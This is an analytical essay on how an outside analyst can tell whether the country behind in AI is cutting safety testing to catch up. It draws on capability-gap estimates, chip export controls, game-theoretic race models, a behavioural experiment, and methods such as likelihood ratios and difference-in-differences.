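# How to tell whether a state that is behind in AI is trading safety for speed

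## The question and the background it needs

The most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China, and the American ones have stayed ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on an index combining many tests, finds that US developers have built every frontier model since 2023. One worry is that the government and companies of the state that is behind may skip tests, release models early or ignore warnings to catch up.

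An outside analyst usually starts with little evidence of whether a state is trading safety for speed. Suppose Chinese developers release several strong models within a few weeks. The release dates alone don't show whether the developers cut safety work to move that fast or were just responding to competitors, customers and investors, as American developers do when they release quickly.

The *laggard*, or lagging state, is the state whose best AI models are less capable than its main rival's. The term also covers that state's developers. In late 2026 the laggard is China. The *leader* is the state whose developers have the most capable models, currently the United States. The *capability gap* is how far apart the two states' best models are, usually given in months. *Trading safety for speed* means dropping or shortening a precaution that would otherwise be taken, in order to have or release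 a system sooner.

Most of the difficulty lies in the words "would otherwise take". Suppose a developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities for one week, has always done so, and would do the same if its country led the world. Its level of safety is low, but it has not traded safety for speed. Suppose another developer has cut its testing from six weeks to one. Its level of safety has fallen, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to a foreign rival, such as a shortage of money, the automation of its tests, or the loss of customers to a domestic competitor. Being behind caused the fall only if the developer would have kept testing for six weeks had its country been level with the leader.

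Examining a developer's practice once can show that its level of safety is low. Showing that safety has fallen takes two comparable examinations, some time apart. Showing what caused the fall takes a comparison, either with the same developer when the gap was narrower or with developers in the leading state who face similar commercial pressure. Evidence that Chinese labs test little is therefore not enough to conclude that the race is making them reckless, because it shows neither a fall in safety nor its cause. Danger can also grow while practice stays the same, since one week of tests may be enough for a weak chatbot but far too little for a model that can break into computer networks.

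### Why the answer matters for chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The safety argument against these controls is that they widen the capability gap, and that a wider gap makes the state that is behind reckless. If both claims are true, the controls make AI more dangerous in one respect, and a government has to weigh that against whatever they achieve. If a wider gap instead gives the leader time to work on safety, the controls are a safety measure. If the gap hardly affects how careful the state that is behind is, this argument fails, and a government has to judge the controls on other grounds.

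The first link is in dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls. It estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and would help its labs close the gap. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, reply that three years of tightening restrictions opened no lasting gap, and that the gap narrowed instead. Both can be right, because the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. The trend alone cannot show whether it would have.

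### Three positions on what the gap does

On one view, a wider gap leads the state that is behind to take more risks. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) come close to this view in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that racing rewards speed over caution, and that each side sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and speeds up in response. A state that saw its rival nearing a weapon able to neutralize its defenses might, they argue, prefer a pre-emptive strike to waiting. But they are writing about racing in general, not chip controls, and the gamble they describe is military. Applying their argument to a Chinese lab that shortens its tests takes a further inference. Their most direct example of putting speed above alignment comes from the leading state, the United States, whose defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that moving too slowly was the greater risk. If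 belief in a race erodes caution, it can therefore do so in the leading state too.

The opposite view, that a wider gap makes things safer, has two versions that are easily confused. In the first, the laggard has little reason to gamble because it has little chance of winning, a result that some formal models of races produce. In the second, the leader gains time. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that US firms should slow down together for the sake of safety even if no deal with China is possible, and treats whether China could catch up meanwhile as a key question. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that the heads of leading US labs for years used the same premise to defend going fast, saying they could not slow down because China would not. The second version makes no claim about the laggard's conduct. A lead could give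 American developers six months for safety work while Chinese developers spent that time cutting corners.

The remaining position is that the gap matters little compared with domestic competition. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. A company with that many domestic rivals has a reason to hurry whatever OpenAI does. Gul is writing about economic strength, so the conclusion about safety is again an inference, though a plausible one. Arbel and Tokson would disagree with it. They think ordinary commercial pressure leaves room for testing, if only because companies fear liability, and that the idea of a national race removes that room. This position therefore depends largely on how much pressure domestic competition creates by itself.

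### The size of the gap in late 2026

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, explains that a gap in months can mean two things. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the laggard's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's current level. Published figures nearly always give the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking one is a forecast. A government deciding whether to trade safety for speed presumably cares more about the forward-looking gap.

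Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, but its data stop in December 2025. Its latest figure compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The figure from October 2025 was three. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is a fair but inexact stand-in for the one between the countries.

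An example shows how uncertain such numbers are. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on November 18, 2025, with 153.5, which makes the lag about five months. But the uncertainty range on Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, OpenAI's GPT-5 was ahead of it in August 2025, more than eight months earlier. If it is at the top, Kimi K2.6 is level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after it.

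Other measures scatter more widely still:

| Source | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) | Performance of top models, from Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% |
| Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* | Analysts' view of where Kimi K3 could bring the gap, July | "weeks" |
| Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* | Score in a UK–US test of hacking ability, July | 32.2% for Kimi K3, 76.2% on average for top US models |
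| Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* | How far Chinese models may fall behind, November | up to nine months |

Part of the scatter comes from the tests. When both sides score near the maximum, a real difference in ability appears as only a few percent, while hard tasks such as hacking separate the models more clearly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures the gap on hacking tasks in months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives its July estimate for open-weight models as four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and finds that the gap has broadly held since. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. Four to seven months is a reasonable working figure, with nine as a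 serious possibility.

The gap in computing power is far greater. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in China, has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, worked out how much electricity the machines inside could draw, and then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. Their estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Huawei site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. This is only one site, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) also puts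 Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

China is only months behind the United States despite having much less computing power, partly because some of its capability comes from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. If US developers slowed down, the capability China derives from them would presumably grow more slowly too. Today's gap is therefore a poor guide to the gap during a pause.

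### From training to release

A developer builds a large language model in stages. In pretraining, thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. The result is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that hold what the model has learned. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many.

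A freshly pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, then set it tasks and reinforce whatever works. The model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Developers often use distillation at this stage.

Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities, unsafe behavior and weak safeguards before others can use it. It overlaps with post-training, because a model that does badly may need more post-training. Skipping the tests saves a limited amount of time. If testing takes one month and a developer is six months behind, dropping every test would still leave it five months behind, and it would have to save any further time elsewhere.

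A developer can release a model by keeping the weights on its own computers and selling access, or by publishing the weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe two events in June 2026 that show the difference. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, citing a possible way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. No order could withdraw that model from everyone, because other people have copies on their own machines.

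Whoever has the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and as AISI points out, the developer cannot recall it. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old one stays available. The tests before release are therefore the last ones that can stop a dangerous open-weight model from spreading, so cutting them is riskier than it would be for a closed model. Some developers offer a model as a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, offering the service in October 2026 and publishing the weights in November, so for some weeks it could still have withheld them.

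Publishing a model's weights is not in itself a sign of recklessness, because it can serve an industrial strategy. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes China's open models as part of such a strategy, and they have attracted many users. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

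### Who acts when a state acts

"China is racing" refers to several bodies. The Communist Party's leaders set aims. Ministries direct money, land, electricity and chips. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires a security assessment and a filing before a public AI service can launch. More than 700 models had completed that filing by the end of 2025. Companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai decide what to train, how long to test it and, within the rules, when to release it.

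These bodies can have conflicting aims. When Washington allowed limited sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, even though it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. Beijing wanted to push demand toward domestic suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint, since a country that wanted the best model above all else would take the better chip. This is persuasive evidence about the next year or two. But it fits just as well with a government that expects a long contest and accepts weaker models now for a stronger chip industry later, and it is little help in judging how carefully anyone tests.

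If a company shortens its tests to beat a domestic rival, that is the company's choice. It is also the state's choice if officials ordered it, rewarded it or waived a rule to allow it. Sometimes a ministry calls for speed while the labs go on testing as before. An analyst therefore has to look for recklessness in the companies and the government separately, using release dates and published test results for the companies, and orders, budgets and changes in the filing rules for the government.

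## Work out what a reckless laggard would do

To avoid fitting a story to the release dates, an analyst can write down beforehand what recklessness would look like. Otherwise, a Chinese lab that publishes a strong model two days after an American rival looks panicked, but if it waits three months, the analyst can decide that it was struggling and skipped its tests to get anything out at all. Game theory helps because anyone who builds a formal model has to state what each side wants, what it knows and what it risks.

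*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the model that best fits the question. They ask when a state would deploy a powerful technology before learning how to limit its dangers, and set out the mathematics in a preliminary draft of November 2022. They assume that whoever first makes the technology work gains a decisive advantage, and they have in mind military and political uses of AI, such as cyberweapons, drone swarms and systems that analyze intelligence.

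### How the race works

Two states compete over many rounds. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's. In the relevant case, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. At the end of every round, each state has the same fixed chance of moving up a level, so the laggard may catch up or overtake.

In each round a state either waits or deploys. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version carries the full disaster risk, δ0, while a version one level weaker carries the smaller, partial disaster risk, δ1. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster or failure.

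| Knowledge level | Risk from the level-1 version | Risk from the level-2 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (laggard) | δ0 | not available |
| 2 (leader) | δ1 | δ0 |
| 3 | none | none |

In the top row, the laggard has only one version to deploy, and it carries the full risk, whereas the leader can get the same performance at a risk of δ1.

Below level 3, an attempt can cause a disaster, win the race, or have no effect. The chance that it has no effect is σ1 for the level-1 version and σ2 for the level-2 version, with σ2 lower because the more powerful version works more often. A laggard's chance of winning with a single attempt is therefore 1 − σ1 − δ0. If both states deploy in the same round, the state with the more powerful version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt has no effect.

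The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Stafford and colleagues call e enmity. It measures how bad it is for a state to see its rival win, compared with a disaster. If the United States were developing a new weapon, they suggest, Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to get there first, while Russia might. They also assume that e is less than 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster. A laggard in this model therefore gambles only when the odds make gambling better than waiting.

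### When the gamble pays

A simplified version with a single decision shows what those odds are. Take a laggard at level 1, and suppose that the leader never causes a disaster itself. Let V be what waiting is worth to the laggard. If it deploys now, it faces a chance δ0 of a disaster, which costs 1, and a chance σ1 that nothing happens and it is back where it started, with V. Otherwise it wins and gets 0. So deploying is worth

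−δ0 + σ1V,

and this is better than V whenever V is less than −δ0/(1 − σ1).

For example, if δ0 is 0.25 and σ1 is 0.5, an attempt has a 25% chance of disaster, a 25% chance of victory and a 50% chance of neither. The threshold is then −0.25/0.5, or −0.5, and the laggard gambles only if waiting is worth less than that. Waiting is worth at least −e, the value of certain defeat. If e is 0.3, even certain defeat is better than −0.5, so the laggard never gambles. If e is 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 times the chance of losing, so the laggard gambles only when that chance exceeds about 83%.

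The same arithmetic covers a laggard that is further behind. Suppose its technology is so poor that an attempt wins only 5% of the time, while the risk of disaster stays at 25%:

| Enmity (e) | An attempt wins 25% of the time | An attempt wins 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never gambles | never gambles |
| 0.6 | gambles if its chance of losing exceeds 83% | never gambles |
| 0.9 | gambles if its chance of losing exceeds 56% | gambles if its chance of losing exceeds 93% |

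In general, the laggard gambles when its chance of losing, multiplied by e and by 1 − σ1, is greater than δ0. Because the terms multiply, a very hostile state may gamble even with mediocre technology, but the less hostile it is, the better its technology must be. If either hostility or technology is low enough, the laggard won't gamble, however high the other is.

This shortcut comes close to the full model. With e at 0.3 and σ1 at 0.5, it implies that a laggard certain to lose will gamble only while δ0 is below 15%. Using the full model with the same values, Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard can refrain from gambling once δ0 passes about 17%. Their figure is slightly higher because waiting can also end in disaster, which makes waiting worse than plain defeat.

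That possibility matters more if the leader is careless. Suppose the laggard with e at 0.3, which never gambled before, is sure to lose unless the leader causes a disaster first. Once the chance of such a disaster rises above about 29%, waiting is worth less than −0.5 and the laggard deploys. It is no more hostile than before, but it now expects a disaster to be fairly likely whatever it does, and winning quickly would stop the leader from causing one. Stafford and colleagues include this motive in their model. It also applies to the leader, which may hurry to finish the race before a reckless laggard causes an accident.

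The rule also depends on what officials believe, which an outsider cannot see. A government with e at 0.3 that believes δ0 is 5%, when it is actually 25%, will gamble once its chance of losing exceeds a third. To an outsider, it looks the same as a much more hostile government that knows the true risk and accepts it.

Better safety can also lead to more deployment. In the same low-enmity case, when δ0 is above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is behind. If safety research brings δ0 below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster can go up. A laggard that starts releasing stronger systems after improving its safeguards may therefore be responding to the safeguards rather than becoming more desperate.

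### Why danger need not rise steadily with the gap

The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* follows from this arithmetic. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close to the leader's level, the laggard cuts corners on safety, and catching up then lowers the shared risk.

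Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Someone far behind gives up. Two runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might get caught, since each can win honestly. The runner most tempted to cheat is somewhat behind and can still win, but only by cutting across a corner.

Catching up makes a hostile laggard safer because the laggard can then choose to deploy a version below its own level, at less risk. In one numerical example, a state deploying the level-1 version runs an 11% risk of disaster per attempt if it is at level 1, but only a 1% risk if it has reached level 2. The performance is the same either way.

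But a level race is sometimes more dangerous than an uneven one. Two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of losing if both wait for full mastery, so waiting is worth −e/2 to each. By the rule above, they start deploying the safer version once e(1 − σ1) exceeds 2δ1. If δ1 is 0.05 and σ1 is 0.5, that happens when e passes 0.2. The laggard in the worked example gambles only if e is above 0.5. Between those two values, the laggard would wait but two level states would not, so catching up adds to the danger. The gap is more dangerous only when hostility, e, is above 0.5.

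This complicates the safety argument against chip export controls. Controls could make a hostile rival more reckless if they push it from level to slightly behind, but could lead it to give up if they push it from slightly behind to far behind. If the rival is only moderately hostile, keeping it behind is safer whether the gap is small or large. The model doesn't convert these positions into months, so a gap of four to seven months could be inside or outside the dangerous range. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the result to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap. They would rather governments reduce enmity, because in their model more enmity never lowers the risk.

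Beijing's reluctance to let Chinese labs buy Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that the government sees some value in waiting. This is a small hint that China isn't close to gambling, because a laggard that was would see very little value in waiting.

The model makes an especially suspect assumption that a laggard can win from behind in any round and that its rival's lead doesn't reduce its own chance of success. Stafford and colleagues note that a race might instead end when one side gets far enough ahead and the other drops out. They expect that corner-cutting would then peak around when the laggard is about to drop out. The dangerous range would still exist, but it would lie further from parity.

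### Where other models disagree

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between racing toward superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. Unlike Stafford and colleagues, they find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are nearly level. The results probably differ because of how each model treats safety. In Roussel and colleagues' model, safety measures reduce capability, so skipping them gives a state a modest boost, which matters most in a close contest. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that catches up has also learned how to get the same performance more safely.

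Which assumption suits AI better depends on how the laggard catches up. A lab that does so through its own research probably learns a good deal about controlling its systems along the way. One that relies on distillation may gain the ability without that knowledge, so catching up might not make it any more cautious.

Roussel and colleagues also describe a case they call subversion, in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is fairly confident of winning, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races alone. This happens only if the laggard sees losing control of the technology as a small enough harm, so its attitude to the danger matters as well as its position. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race between two firms in which only the leader's capability creates danger. They find that the follower races at full speed until it catches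 up, even where the leader holds back. According to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, information about a rival can raise or lower risk, and it lowers risk when states discover that they are far apart and compete less.

### How people behave in such a race

All of these models assume players who calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them to act as companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more that round. Players could see each other's past choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds and then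 had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2.

Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback at the end that would wipe out their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

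Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, and it did not. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, people chose Unsafe about 64% of the time. So the level of danger had some effect, but they detected no difference between 60% and 90%.

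The clearest other pattern was that people followed their opponents. In a regression that controlled for each player's first move, an Unsafe choice by the opponent in one round multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the same regression, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of playing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but the effect shrank and was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out the first-round choice (−0.238, p = 0.113). Both figures apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe choice the relationship reversed, and people further behind were, if anything, slightly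 less likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that assumed race position had the same effect in all situations, position made no significant difference. The effect of the opponent's choice is more robust, though it also just misses significance (p = 0.057) in the analysis they had planned in advance for the question about risk preferences.

It is also hard to tell in this game whether a player is copying its opponent or reacting to falling behind. If one player chooses Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player both sees an Unsafe choice and loses half a step to its opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that each choice depends on everything that happened before it, so their figures describe associations and don't establish that one move caused the next.

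In the game, only the winner, or players who tied, could suffer the setback, so a participant who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the higher payment every round. But a state that loses control of a dangerous system suffers the consequences whether or not it was winning. Laggards therefore risked less by being reckless in the experiment than they would in a real race, and the experiment still found only a faint effect of lagging.

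The risk was also private, so a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Stafford and colleagues get the same main results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, so this alone doesn't disqualify the experiment. But private risk removes the motive to act first in order to prevent a rival's disaster, so the experiment can't test that motive. It also didn't vary enmity, which matters a great deal in their model. The participants were strangers competing for £2, with no history of sanctions or military threats between them.

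The experiment supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that people who are not especially fond of risk will take more of it when they see a rival doing so. That could apply to ministers and lab directors too, but a minister acts over years, through agencies and companies with conflicting aims, and has advisers who can object. The participants also saw every unsafe choice their opponent made, whereas governments seldom know how long a foreign lab tested a model, so they may react to rumors and release dates.

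### What to look for

To apply this to AI, an analyst has to decide what counts as deployment. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a deployment can end the race, which Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro did not do. The theory applies only loosely to ordinary commercial releases, where no decisive prize is at stake. Closer equivalents would be putting a barely tested system into military or intelligence use, or letting AI run a lab's own research with few checks. Waiting corresponds to testing for longer, and deploying the weaker, better understood version corresponds to releasing a lesser model while holding back the strongest.

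With that translation, a laggard that is trading safety for speed because it is behind should behave roughly as follows:

- Shortcuts come in bursts, at moments when waiting suddenly looks hopeless, for example after a breakthrough by the leader or when new chip controls threaten to shut the laggard out. A slow shortening of tests over several years fits this poorly.
- With the gap unchanged, precautions shrink when relations get worse and recover when they improve. The change shows first in systems with military or intelligence uses, and least in consumer products.
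- Precautions are weakest when the laggard is behind but still has a real chance of winning. They are stronger when it is far behind and, if hostility is high, when it has drawn level by its own research. Roussel and colleagues would expect the low point near parity instead, so a developer whose testing gets shorter as it draws level would favor their model.
- Precautions drop soon after the leader visibly takes a risk. If the leader slows down for safety, a laggard that fears the technology keeps up its testing, while one that does not fear it cuts its tests to overtake. Speed alone proves little during such a pause, since a careful follower would also use the time to catch up.

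## Separate recklessness from ordinary competition

The race models' predictions are useful only where they differ from what ordinary competition would produce. An analyst needs to know what else could explain a hurried release before treating it as evidence of recklessness.

### Other reasons for fast, lightly tested releases

Chinese developers compete with one another for users and money. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), finds that many different companies develop the country's open-weight models and have varied plans for earning money from them. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026. A lab raising money has a reason to show investors a new model soon, whether or not its country is behind. But this incentive is not entirely separate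 from the gap, because investors may pay more for a lab that keeps up with OpenAI.

Following also takes less time than leading, because followers can skip most of the methods that the leader tried without success. Stanford HAI recounts that many Chinese labs at first built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. A lab that starts this way can develop a model much faster and still test it for as long as before.

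Some developers may test lightly because they think their models add little danger. If a more capable American model has been on sale for six months, anyone who wants help with hacking could already have tried it. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can cut off someone who misuses a downloaded copy. A developer can still sincerely believe that its models add little danger, but it should then become more careful as they improve. DeepSeek's risk policy from around the start of December 2026 fits this, since it sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*).

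Thorough testing also takes a lot of computing power and specialists' time. In a hacking test, a model may work for hours on a simulated network, many times over, and specialists then have to review what it did. Chinese labs have far fewer chips than American ones, so some may test less because they lack the computing power to do more. In that case chip controls would make models less safe without making anyone desperate, and extra computing power or outside testers could fix the problem. But a lab still decides how to divide the computing power it has, so scarcity doesn't excuse everything. If its total computing power grows while the amount it uses for testing shrinks, shortage is a poor explanation.

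A lab may also test a model without publishing the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately. The count also gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship.

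Finally, a lab may focus on whatever the regulator checks. Graylin and Rosenwasser list Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media (2022) and generative AI (2023), with mandatory labels on AI-made content since September 2025. Much of this regulation concerns content, labeling and child protection. A lab that assigns nine of its ten safety staff to these topics will do only limited testing for hacking ability, and would do the same even if China were ahead.

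These explanations can all be partly true at once, but each leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | What an analyst should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Domestic rivalry and fundraising | Launches cluster around domestic rivals' launches and funding rounds, and the hurry continues after the gap closes |
| A known path to follow | Development gets faster while testing time stays the same, and progress slows near the frontier |
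| Belief that weaker models add little danger | Testing grows as models approach the frontier |
| Shortage of computing power and staff | Testing recovers when a lab gets more chips, even if the gap stays the same |
| Unpublished testing | Outside testers find sound safeguards in models that came with no published results |
| Regulation aimed at other risks | Labs check content carefully and dangerous abilities lightly, whatever the gap |

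More testing near the frontier is an ambiguous sign, because Stafford and colleagues also expect a hostile laggard to become more careful once it has caught up through its own research.

### How much one observation should count

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the observation if the state that is behind is reckless, divided by its probability under ordinary competition. A ratio above 1 favors recklessness, and a ratio below 1 favors ordinary competition. If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't help distinguish the two, however alarming it may be.

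All the numbers in the following example are invented. An analyst begins by thinking there is a 20% chance that the laggard is trading safety for speed, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The analyst then makes three observations:

| Observation | Probability if reckless | Probability under ordinary competition | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs release strong models in quick succession | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
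| Labs publish few test results | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| A lab holds back its strongest model for safety reasons | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

The analyst updates the odds by multiplying them by each of the three observations' ratios. Together the ratios multiply to 0.9, so the odds become 0.225. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 0.225/1.225, or about 18%, which is close to the starting estimate.

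Suppose instead that the analyst has one document, in which officials tell a lab to launch before it finishes its safety tests. If such a document would surface 30% of the time when the laggard is reckless and 5% of the time when it is not, the ratio is 6. The odds of recklessness rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and the probability from 20% to 60%. One observation that is rare under ordinary competition is stronger evidence of recklessness than a long list of common ones.

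Failing to find the document is also evidence, but weaker. An outsider would fail to find one 70% of the time if the laggard were reckless and 95% of the time if it were not. That ratio, about 0.74, lowers the probability of recklessness from 20% to 16%. If officials give such orders by telephone, even a reckless state would rarely leave a document, so failing to find one would barely change the probability.

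American developers provide a rough guide to how likely a behavior is under ordinary competition. If four in ten of them release models at a certain pace, 40% is a sensible starting figure for the chance that a Chinese lab competing normally would do the same. Nobody has a sample of states known to be reckless about AI, so the probability under recklessness is a judgment, and it helps to try a range. If the document's ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 10, the final probability is between 43% and 71%.

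### Count a common cause only once

Multiplying ratios is correct only if the observations are independent once one knows whether the laggard is reckless, and often they aren't. For example, a lab that is about to sell shares and wants to impress investors may release models closer together, launch each one sooner after training, write shorter technical reports, publish fewer test results and leave more faults for users to find. If each of these has a ratio of 1.5, an analyst who multiplies all five raises the probability of recklessness from 20% to 65%. But if a single rush before the share sale produced all of them, their combined ratio is about 1.5, and the probability rises to only 27%.

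To avoid counting the same evidence twice, an analyst can ask how likely each new observation is given those already counted. If labs that launch soon after training nearly always write short reports, whether or not they are reckless, a short report adds almost no evidence of recklessness once the early launch has been counted.

The same applies to news coverage. Reuters reported SemiAnalysis's count of 857 models, and China Economic Review summarized the Reuters story, so an analyst who reads all three has seen only one count.

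### Compare with the past and with the leader

A change in the laggard's behavior also needs to be compared with any change in the leader's over the same period. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the laggard's average training-to-launch interval, the time from the end of a model's training to its public release, falls from 90 days to 60, while the leader's falls from 100 to 75. Better automation of tests and tougher commercial competition may have taken about 25 days off everyone's interval, which would leave only 5 days of the laggard's 30-day fall particular to the laggard. The one-third fall in its interval therefore doesn't show that it dropped a third of its precautions.

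Statisticians call this comparison *difference in differences*. The result depends somewhat on how one measures the change. In percentages, the leader's interval fell by 25%. The same percentage fall would have cut the laggard's interval from 90 days to 67.5, so 7.5 days of its decline are particular to the laggard. Either figure is small enough that it could be due to chance. If the average covers six releases, one model released 30 days early would lower it by 5 days.

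The comparison assumes that without the race both intervals would have changed alike, which may be wrong. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players tended to follow an opponent's unsafe move, and the leader may also be hurrying because of the laggard. If fear of China caused 10 days of the leader's 25-day cut, ordinary causes explain only 15 days, and racing explains 15 days of the laggard's 30-day cut. The comparison can also overstate the effect of racing. The leader's models are more capable and may need longer tests each year, so its interval might fall less than the laggard's even if both were equally careful.

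### Changes in chip controls as natural experiments

Even a clear difference between the laggard's safety testing and the leader's doesn't show that the gap in AI caused it. Researchers need a *natural experiment*, an event that changes the gap, or the laggard's hopes of closing it, for reasons unrelated to how labs test. Changes in US chip controls are the obvious candidates because they have gone in both directions. If tighter controls make Chinese labs reckless, testing should shrink after controls tighten and recover after they loosen. A slow trend with some other cause would continue through both changes.

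The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs US controls on chip exports. It can require a license to export a chip and vary how readily it grants one. Until January 2026 a "presumption of denial" applied to exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, and some lawyers describe that policy as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced it with case-by-case review and set conditions, including that shipments of a chip to China not exceed half of those to US customers.

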